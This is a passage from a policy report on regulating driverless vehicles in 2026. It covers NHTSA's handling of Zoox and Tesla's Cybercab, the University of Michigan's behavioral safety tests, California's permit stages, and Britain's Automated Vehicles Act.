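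After the federal grant, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had also recently recalled its software over how the vehicles handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox still got further than Cruise, which sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but, InsideEVs reports, never received one.

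### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the vehicle complied with all applicable federal standards and started carrying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable". Tesla's shares fell more than 5% on the news, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

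The companies' positions are now very different, although both vehicles lack a steering wheel and pedals:

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Tesla's certification that it meets every applicable standard |
| Federal limit on numbers | 2,500 a year for two years | None |
| Sales to the public | Forbidden | Tesla aims for first deliveries by the end of 2026 |
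| Federal reporting | Extra reports on crashes and stops | The crash reports that every ADS company must file |

DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla maintains the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to a car that drives itself. This is a reasonable view of the rules' purpose, since mirrors let a driver see behind and a Cybercab has no driver. Morrison himself calls it "pretty common sense" that such a vehicle doesn't need mirrors. He also says that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly. The missing wheel is therefore probably less of a legal problem for Tesla than the missing pedal and mirrors.

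But Zoox made essentially the same argument, and NHTSA didn't accept it. The agency has also proposed removing the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive, which it would hardly need to do if they were already exempt from it. Tesla could answer that the proposal only clarifies the rule, and NHTSA does describe some of the changes as clarifying definitions. Still, on the public evidence, Tesla has the weaker case.

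*NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that in mid-September NHTSA also asked whether a human could operate the Cybercab. A vehicle without permanent controls can still accept a plug-in set, and NHTSA's proposed pedal exception covers only vehicles that no human will ever operate. A Cybercab that a technician could drive might therefore not qualify, even if the exception is adopted.

Tesla had to give the US safety agency sworn answers about the Cybercab by October 30 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*, 2026). On November 6, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla had answered all 21 of the agency's questions, but that the public version of its reply contained no information. Outsiders therefore can't see which standards Tesla thinks it may ignore, or why.

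If NHTSA decides against Tesla, the company could still apply for an exemption. Until July 2026, an exemption might not have covered vehicles Tesla had already built, but a new interim rule lets the administrator extend one to vehicles made before it was granted. The exemption would presumably come with a cap and conditions like Zoox's.

A separate complaint alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA began evaluating the petition on October 9. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as supporting evidence and records no crashes or injuries. The petition covers both the Cybercab and the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and pedals, so the alleged speeding is unrelated to the Cybercab's lack of those controls.

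The Cybercab would have failed a data-only test too, although the federal audit of mirrors and pedals that nobody would use can look like a good argument for data-only licensing. By July, Tesla's robotaxis had driven far too few unsupervised miles to show that they crash less often than human drivers, and Tesla launched the Cybercab without the conclusive data that Musk had made a condition in 2024.

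### Rewriting the design rules

NHTSA would prefer not to grant exemptions one company at a time, so it is changing the standards themselves. By late October 2026 it had proposed these changes for vehicles without manual controls:

| Announced or published | Standard | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 16 | Transmission | No need to display the selected gear |
| March 16 | Defrosting and wipers | The standards no longer apply |
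| April 1 | Tyre information | The label goes on the left, since there is no driver's side |
| June 26 | Brakes | No hand or foot control, but the same stopping distances |
| October 23 | Lighting | New equipment specifications, including cyan lights |

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* adds plans to update the rules on dashboard controls, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels.

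In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that for vehicles humans will never drive, NHTSA wants to keep the same performance requirements but "get rid of the design-restricting elements". The brake proposal fits this approach. An ADS-equipped vehicle that keeps manual controls must still meet all the existing requirements, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

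The method works less well for wipers, because an ADS needs clear cameras and laser sensors rather than the clear windscreen a driver needs. NHTSA proposes to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the wiper and defroster standards, and its summary of the proposal doesn't mention an equivalent requirement for sensors. A driverless vehicle with mud on its cameras might then comply with every federal equipment standard, and NHTSA would have to treat the problem as a safety defect after it appeared on the road.

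The lighting proposal, by contrast, adds a specification. Carmakers use cyan lights to show other road users that an ADS is driving. The lights help pedestrians who would otherwise look for a driver's face, but they only work if every carmaker uses the same colour, which is a good reason to have a design rule. The headline of Carter (2026), *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that Tesla benefits most from the other changes. Zoox would benefit too, since it needed an exemption from the same lighting standard.

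NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes these revisions. That would save time, but it would also remove the step in which the agency now examines the ADS. Zoox has to report its stops and publish its maps because it asked for an exemption. A company whose vehicle complies with the revised standards wouldn't have to ask for one, so NHTSA couldn't attach such conditions. Whether this matters depends on how soon the agency sets a standard for the driving itself.

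### A federal standard for driving

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. It scheduled the first notice in the rulemaking (2127-AM99) for October 2026. Morrison said the agency would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", meaning skills such as stopping for a school bus, and then set tests to measure them. He wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

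By law, a federal vehicle standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. Because US law relies on self-certification, manufacturers must also be able to determine for themselves whether their vehicles pass the test. Morrison wants them to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. This is easy for stopping distance, which they can measure, but much harder for a skill such as yielding to an ambulance, where the right response depends on the traffic and where the ambulance is going.

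In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The topics include emergency crews, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash, which closely match the failures at Waymo and Cruise. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July would require the agency to set minimum standards for dealing with emergency crews.

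The U.S. Department of Transportation has included this work in a national strategy, *America Leads* (2026), which focuses on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. It posted the strategy on the day the Cybercab entered service. To speed up the standards, NHTSA is also funding A2SCEND, a consortium run with an affiliate of the standards body SAE International. The consortium has $5 million and three years to gather data and help create the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA hopes the consortium's work will lead to a single national standard in place of differing state rules.

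Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that the consortium should not replace binding requirements made through the usual federal process, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* by the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy group. In a federal rulemaking, the agency has to publish a proposal and take comments from anyone, and it can order a recall if a vehicle breaks the final rule. A consortium's standard isn't binding until a government adopts it. The Eno Center expects the consortium's work to influence federal and state rules, but points out that only Congress could use it to override state law.

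NHTSA hasn't said that A2SCEND will replace the rulemaking, so the objection is more a warning than a criticism of the plan. The warning is reasonable because a three-year project announced in July 2026 ends in mid-2029, several months after Morrison wants the federal standard finished. If NHTSA waits for the consortium, it will miss his deadline, and in the meantime the consortium's drafts could become the standard in practice.

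### The University of Michigan's two tests

Henry Liu, the Michigan engineering professor who told Zipper that Waymo's safety should be checked in controlled experiments, has helped design such experiments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for an outside body to run. Both treat the ADS as a black box, so the tester needs no access to its code.

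The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, chose 14 skills for city driving. These skills cover the types of collision that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021.

For each skill, the researchers identify the numbers that define the situation. When another car cuts in, these are its distance and speed relative to the vehicle under test. They took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset to see which combinations occur in traffic, then graded each combination by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. If fewer than 1% of human drivers in such situations brake that hard, the case is high-risk, and if no human does, the researchers leave it out as infeasible. They pick cases at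 low, medium and high risk, with more from the high end, and run each one three times. A vehicle fails a skill if it collides even once, and it fails the whole test if it fails any skill.

The vehicle under test used Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 ADS that many researchers use. It drove in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track, by day and in dry weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. It passed six skills and failed eight. Some of the results were:

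| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Join a busy roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car that strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Respond to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

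An examiner who tested the software only at crosswalks would have concluded that it could handle pedestrians crossing the road, but it hit most of those who crossed elsewhere.

A pass is also limited evidence of safety. The cutting-in test had 108 runs, three for each of 36 cases. If the runs are independent, completing all of them without a collision rules out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 2.8% in situations of that kind. These situations are mostly difficult and rare, so the result is still some evidence of safety, but a fleet would encounter many more than 108 of them.

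The pass mark counts only collisions. Autoware overreacted 81% of the time when the car cut in, and it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian left the crosswalk, but it still passed both skills. The researchers recorded this overcaution but didn't penalise it. A federal test with the same pass mark would miss vehicles that stop in front of ambulances, one of the problems that prompted NHTSA to write a standard.

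In the second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, the vehicle makes whole trips through simulated traffic instead of running set scenarios, and the result is an estimate of its crash rate. To check that the traffic was realistic, the researchers tested simulated human drivers in it. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's real crash data.

Waiting for crashes in ordinary traffic would take too long, so the simulator makes some of the other drivers behave dangerously more often than they really would. The researchers then correct for this with a standard statistical technique called importance sampling, in which each crash counts in proportion to

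weight = p ÷ q

where p is the probability of those events in normal traffic and q is their probability in the test. Suppose that drivers really swerve in front of someone once in 100,000 miles, and the simulator makes them do it once in 100. A crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate comes out the same on average as it would in ordinary traffic, after far fewer miles.

Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found, without looking for it, that the software could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. They told the developers, who fixed the fault.

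Liu and colleagues then tried the method on a real track, using a Lincoln running Autoware and a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The Tesla passed on both skills tested, one involving another vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user. They ran these tests only to show that physical testing was feasible, and two of the 14 skills are too few to judge the car by.

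These results show that the tests can detect a bad driver. Regulators also need to know whether the tests can distinguish a good driver from a very good one. Testing Autoware can't show that, because the researchers say it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Testing Waymo's software would be much more informative, because its record on real roads is long enough to check the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicted about the right number of injury crashes for Waymo, regulators would have some reason to trust it for a newcomer with no record.

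### Whether companies could game the tests

Developers could program an automated driving system to cheat a test even more easily than Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, because the system always tracks its location and could distinguish the Mcity test track from a city street.

Unintentionally training an ADS to pass the tests may be a bigger problem than deliberate cheating. Developers train an ADS on examples, and if they know the test cases, they will naturally include them. The software may then handle those cases very well without having learned the general skill. Morrison wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a vehicle passes, and this aim makes the problem more likely because it favours fixed tests that they can rehearse.

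One reply is that a driving test is meant to be rehearsed for, which is right as long as the test covers the skill broadly. If every developer trained its software to stop for school buses because NHTSA tests for it, children would be safer. But software that had learned to stop for a school bus only on a straight, dry road would pass a narrow test and still endanger children on a bend in the rain.

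NHTSA could broaden the test by adapting the Michigan method. It would publish the pass mark and the range of distances and speeds, then draw the actual cases at random on the day of the test. To be sure of passing, a vehicle would have to handle the whole range. The procedure would still be objective because anyone could repeat it, but a borderline vehicle might pass one day and fail the next. It is unclear whether a court would accept that much chance in a federal safety standard.

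The Driving Intelligence Test is harder to rehearse, because the traffic responds to the vehicle and no two trips are alike. But the simulator, TeraSim, is open-source, so a developer could train its ADS against the same simulated drivers for millions of miles. The ADS might then learn those drivers' habits, including any that real drivers don't share. The examiner could keep a private version of the simulated traffic, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check the examiner's work.

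However the test is designed, regulators will still need to compare its results with how the vehicles later perform in traffic. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, where there was no test for the software to recognise. Cameras on Austin's school buses provided a similar check on Waymo's vehicles.

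## Licensing in stages: California's permits and the drug-trial proposal

Licensing based on safety data alone is circular, because a developer needs permission to run driverless vehicles before it can collect the driverless record that approval requires. Test miles with a safety driver aboard don't solve this, because they reflect how the software and the human perform together. A regulator has to approve the first driverless vehicle based on other evidence, such as simulation, track tests or an argument about the design.

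An advocate can reply that data should decide only the final, commercial licence, not the test permit. That position is consistent, but it leaves open how a regulator should decide on the test permit, which puts the first driverless vehicles among the public.

Staged licensing deals with the problem by letting exposure grow with the evidence. Suppose an ADS has driven n miles without an injury crash. As before, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. Over the next m miles in similar conditions, it should therefore cause, on average, no more than

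3 × m ÷ n

injury crashes. If the next stage only doubles the total distance, m equals n and the limit is three, however short the record. If a company goes straight from 50,000 test miles to 50 million miles of service, the limit is about 3,000. The actual number might be far lower, but the test miles can't show that.

### Approving vehicles as regulators approve drugs

Alex John London and David Danks, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed modelling the stages on drug approval. Rea describes their first version in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*. It began with simulated "pre-clinical trials", then moved to limited driving with trained human "co-pilots", and then to testing under permits whose restrictions eased as the system met its goals. London and Danks gave a fuller account in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018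 conference paper.

The drug-trial proposal starts from a problem with performance standards. These standards need a known setting. The American brake test, for example, fixes the speed, the surface and the temperature of the brakes. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road suits a steady speed. An automated driving system has to identify its own situation and choose what to do, and nobody can list every situation in advance. Regulators don't know which features identify each situation, whether those features hold in another city, or how quickly a vehicle can recover after misreading a situation. The Cruise car in San Francisco mistook a person underneath it for a side collision and never corrected the error.

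This argument shows that a vehicle can pass every test on a list and still be unsafe in situations that aren't on it. The tests can still be useful, since a regulator can clearly define a situation such as a stopped school bus. London and Danks doubt that standards for recognising situations are possible. That now looks too pessimistic given the University of Michigan's tests, although those don't cover every type of collision.

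London and Danks would have the regulator approve an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software, and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will drive and what it will encounter there. Their example is a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots. If the same truck, with the same software, starts delivering to any address in the city, it counts as a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation.

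Each ensemble would go through three phases:

| Phase | Setting | What moves the system on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-phase testing | Simulators and closed sites, where developers look for the points at which it fails | The developer believes it can handle the situations it is likely to meet, and can give the regulator full details of the ensemble |
| Transitional testing | Real roads under close monitoring, with easy conditions first | The developer and the regulator agree that it can operate independently in its intended area |
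| Confirmatory testing | Uncontrolled traffic, at first with engineers who can intervene | It meets the regulator's benchmarks for safety and reliability |

The benchmarks might be a number of hours without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate, and approval would cover only the conditions in which the system had met them. Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does for a new drug. The regulator could compel developers to hand over all their data, but would keep trade secrets confidential. It could also order changes to a vehicle it had already approved. London and Danks don't propose any numbers, and leave the question of how safe is safe enough to deliberation and public comment.

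London and Danks would use crash data but distrust raw totals. They call a claim that a vehicle has gone two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" because it doesn't specify where the vehicle drove. That understates the figure's value. At the human crash rate in Waymo's current benchmark, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Such a record is strong evidence about safety on the streets where the fleet drove, though it may be weak evidence about snow or freeways. London and Danks want developers to fill that gap with planned tests.

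### How far the drug comparison holds

Robotaxi trips aren't randomly assigned the way treatments are in a drug trial, a problem that also weakened Slotkin's comparison. A ride-hail company with both robotaxis and human drivers in one area could fix this by choosing at random which to send to each customer. The two groups would then face the same streets, hours and weather, which would settle several disputes about Waymo's human benchmark.

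Consent is harder to arrange. A patient agrees to join a trial, and a passenger agrees to get into a robotaxi, but nobody asks nearby pedestrians. London and Danks accept this as a legitimate ethical concern, but answer that some learning has to happen on real roads and that a regulator with the power to stop the experiment can act on the public's behalf. Pedestrians don't consent to learner drivers either, but most people accept the risk because the learner has a supervisor and must pass a test before driving alone. The objection is therefore strongest against companies that skip the supervised stage.

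An ADS may also get new software soon after approval, whereas a drug company sells the same pill it tested. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. Taken literally, this would keep every fleet in trials permanently. Waymo drives enough to check a new version's injury rate within days, but a small company might need months, which would give it a reason to delay useful updates.

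London and Danks admit that their system would slow development, but they think the gains in safety and trust would probably outweigh the delay. They don't estimate the size of either effect. On RAND's assumptions, a long delay leads to many additional deaths, so the case for stages depends on how quickly a good system can get through them.

### California's three permits

California has had a system of stages for years, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed a thorough revision on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment, which means any operation outside a testing programme. For a driverless vehicle, the main requirements are:

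| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test miles needed first, ordinary vehicles | No minimum | 50,000 with a driver | Another 50,000 without one |
| Test miles needed first, heavy trucks | No minimum | 500,000 with a driver | Another 500,000 without one |
| Regular reports besides collisions and mileage | System failures, hard braking | Stranded vehicles, hard braking | Stranded vehicles |
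| Fares | No | No | Only with a separate passenger-service permit |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until the company gives it up or the DMV withdraws it |

Before any of this, the company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the roads they are intended for as closely as practicable. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Its test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with no at-fault injury crash in that time and no drink-driving conviction for ten years.

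At every stage the company submits a description of its safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts. For driverless testing and deployment, it also submits a plan for how emergency crews should approach, disable and move the vehicle. Since July 2026, makers of ordinary driverless vehicles have also had to certify that staff will answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. If emergency officials declare an area closed, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

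The reports cover several of the failures at Cruise and Waymo that did not show up in crash rates. For each stranded vehicle, the company must say how long the vehicle blocked the lane, whether it obstructed an emergency crew or stood on railway tracks, and whether others from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. A hard-braking report covers braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it cuts the speed by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. Hard braking is far more common than crashes, so it can reveal a problem sooner. But the DMV stops requiring regular braking reports once a vehicle is in deployment, when the fleet is likely to be largest.

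During supervised testing, the company must report every time the driver took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This gives the DMV some idea of how many crashes the drivers are preventing. But the regulation defines a system failure as a malfunction, so a company might argue that a takeover doesn't count if every part worked as designed and the software made a poor decision. Exponent described the Cruise dragging in those terms.

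A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Ahsan and colleagues list four stages for this permission as well: a pilot with a driver, a pilot without one, then deployment with a driver and deployment without one. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the April revision did not change the commission's requirements.

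**Changes after approval.** A company with a California deployment permit must apply again before it enters a new area or type of road, changes its operating hours, adds a vehicle model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It also needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. This is close to how London and Danks treat the delivery truck. But new software, even a complete replacement of the driving program, requires a new application only if it leads to one of those changes.

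The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet in a particular area, restrict it to certain roads, weather or hours, or require a human aboard. It can do so immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard, and it must lift the restriction once the company convinces it that the problem is fixed. These powers give the DMV a milder option than the full suspension it imposed on Cruise in 2023. They would also allow the kind of limit Austin's schools wanted during school-bus hours. Ahsan and colleagues note that Texas forbids local governments to regulate driverless vehicles, so Austin could only request that limit.

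### How much of a permit rests on data

The required 50,000 miles prove very little about the crash rate. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance and have an 83% chance of none. A system with ten times that rate would still have about a 15% chance of none, and a higher chance if a safety driver prevented some crashes. The regulation doesn't require the miles to be free of crashes. They give problems a chance to appear, like the 100 landings that European rules required of airlines. Ten cars, each driving as much as a Waymo car did in spring 2026, would finish the miles in five weeks.

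The rest of the permit is a mixture:

| Requirement | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Reports on collisions, system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles | Measured driving |
| Safety case | The company's argument, with test results among the evidence |
| Emergency plan, training of remote staff, insurance | Documents |
| Compliance with traffic law and federal vehicle standards | The company's own certification |
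| Final decision on deployment | The DMV's judgement |

For that decision, the company must satisfy the DMV through testing that the ADS doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits what the Cruise car did to a pedestrian who was already hurt. In the notation used earlier for data-only licensing, California sets neither h nor k. A company therefore can't calculate in advance whether its record is good enough, and two officials could reach different answers from the same file. But this flexibility also lets the department refuse a vehicle that rarely crashes but passes stopped school buses.

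The regulation also doesn't provide for a state examiner to test the vehicle's driving, as an examiner would test a person applying for a license. The DMV relies on what companies submit. But companies sign their deployment plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a deployment permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

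Until April 2026, California didn't allow companies even to test driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says this rule kept driverless trucks out of the state while they advanced in Texas. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, from the trade press, says California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, even though several of the developers are based in the state.

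The complaint about delay is fair, but the delay came from a weight-based ban, and no amount of evidence could have earned a banned truck a permit. The new process is long, but companies can complete it. Twenty trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish each 500,000-mile stage in 50 days. A company can drive up to 400,000 of the supervised miles in other states if it gives California the same reports on them, and it must drive at least 100,000 miles of each stage in California.

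Even a million miles wouldn't establish a truck's injury rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show a rate matching the national one, which covers vehicles of all kinds. The DMV therefore also limits exposure by restricting routes and cargo. Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes and may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. They may not carry oversize loads or bulk liquids in tanks.

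The truck drivers' union Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV on August 5, 2026. The suit names several state agencies (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the union alleges that the DMV didn't properly analyse the economic and human costs of driverless trucks. It has also raised concerns about safety, including in emergencies. The union, which has a direct interest, estimates that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

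The industry responds that driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute (2026), calls the suit obstructionist. A good safety record would help answer the union's worries about danger, but it has no bearing on whether the state counted the lost jobs. Licensing based only on safety data would leave that question to some other part of government.

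By August 18, despite the suit, the developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks in California, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

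## The safety case as the gate: Britain's 2024 Act and the UN regulation

California's DMV reads a description of a company's safety case along with the rest of the application. Under a United Nations regulation drafted in 2026, an authority mainly judges the safety case itself before a maker can sell a driverless vehicle. Britain plans to combine that regulation with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A maker can include its crash record in a safety case, but it must also explain why it expects that record to continue.

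### A safety case for left turns

A full safety case covers everything an ADS does. A small one could cover only unprotected left turns, in which a car in the United States turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow giving it priority. The numbers in this example are invented.

The maker claims that its automated driving system causes no more than five collisions per million such turns on city streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour. It took that maximum collision rate from human crash data.

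To support the claim, the maker divides the turn into things the ADS must do. It must see oncoming traffic far enough away, judge whether the gap is long enough, notice anyone crossing the street it is turning into, and finish the turn. The maker can then work out what each of these requires. Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and has to travel 16 metres to clear the oncoming lane, which takes four seconds. If the maker wants two seconds to spare, the ADS must be able to see any oncoming car within

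distance = v × (4 + 2)

where v is the oncoming car's speed in metres per second. At 35 miles an hour the distance is 94 metres. To allow for someone doing 50, it is 134 metres.

The maker then offers three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 2 collisions in 2 million turns | Simulated drivers behave like real ones |
| Test track | The ADS detects oncoming cars at 150 metres and makes 300 turns without a collision | The testers chose the right situations |
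| Public roads, with a safety driver | 20,000 turns without a collision, in gaps like those in the simulator | The maker reports every intervention |

With 95% confidence, the track turns rule out only collision rates above 1 in 100, and the road turns rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700. Both limits are far above five in a million, so the claim depends on the simulator. The road turns are useful mainly for checking that the simulator is realistic.

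A reviewer then asks what happens when a bus waiting to turn the other way hides everything more than 40 metres down the road. A car doing 35 miles an hour covers 40 metres in 2.6 seconds, and the turn takes four seconds. Being able to detect cars at 150 metres doesn't help when the bus blocks the view, and the simulated streets had no buses in that position. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because the claim fails unless the maker can answer it. The maker could program the car to edge forward until it can see 134 metres, and test that, or route the car around such junctions. Otherwise the maker has to narrow the claim.

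The reviewer found the problem before anyone was hurt, which can't be done by counting crashes, but the method worked only because somebody thought of the bus.

Data-only licensing can be written as a very short safety case. The claim is that the ADS is safe enough, the evidence is its crash rate, and the argument is that the future will resemble the past. A new software version, a new city or a fault shared by the whole fleet could make that argument fail, and a regulator who looks only at the crash record has no reason to ask about them.

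### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Before that, two official law reform bodies, the Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland, had spent four years reviewing the subject. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three layers of control. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical safety. The Secretary of State for Transport can then authorise it as self-driving, but only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". After that, a regulator monitors its safety data and can enforce the rules, and independent investigators look into incidents.

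When deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

The law already uses "careful and competent" as a benchmark for human drivers. The Law Commissions had also considered requiring automated vehicles to match a driver who is never to blame for an accident, or to be safer overall than the average driver. The second option is close to data-only licensing with k = 1, because an authority could check it by comparing crash rates. Everyone who answered the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much more to require. The government regards "careful and competent"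 as a higher standard than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It rejected anything stricter, partly because nobody had defined a stricter standard and partly because extra British requirements could delay the vehicles and their benefits.

On 17 June 2026 the department published a draft of the statement. It contains ten principles, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft describes good driving mostly as behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. It also includes two requirements that apply only to automated vehicles. The vehicle must stay within the limits of its authorisation, and its maker must design it for the territory where it will drive.

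The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which grants type approvals, have adapted the framework that British driving examiners use so they can use it to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a stricter test for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

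The Department for Transport cites Waymo's 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes and the insurance study with Swiss Re as evidence that current vehicles do better than the average driver, though it warns that the findings come from one company and from outside Britain. It uses these figures to help choose a standard, but a company can't meet that standard by producing figures of its own.

The weak point is the department's belief that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will also make the roads safer. That is plausible, but an ADS could pass every behavioural test and still have a fault no human has. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian belonged to a fleet that had driven normally for millions of miles. Only results can show whether the Act has achieved its second aim of safer roads, and the Act requires the minister to assess the performance of authorised vehicles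 every year.

Under the Act, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its maker or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody aboard can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. A person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence such as speeding if the car was driving itself. The regulator can fine the companies, order them to make changes, or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and the penalty is heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. In Britain, a company that left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports, as Cruise did, would risk much more than a fine.

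Most of this system is not yet running. In June 2026 the department still had to consult on the details of authorisation, and the government's target for the whole Act has been the second half of 2027. The government did bring passenger permits forward, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for one to carry passengers with or without a driver aboard. The government grants the permit, but in London the city's transport authority, Transport for London, must also consent.

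Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported on 4 September that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. Uber and Wayve, a British developer, had begun carrying paying passengers the day before under older licensing rules. Transport for London licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a human must sit in the driver's seat and remains legally responsible throughout. The trial's crash record will therefore reflect the combined performance of Wayve's software and a professional driver. The trial lasts a year and covers up to 15 cars, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had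 yet launched in Europe.

### What the UN regulation requires

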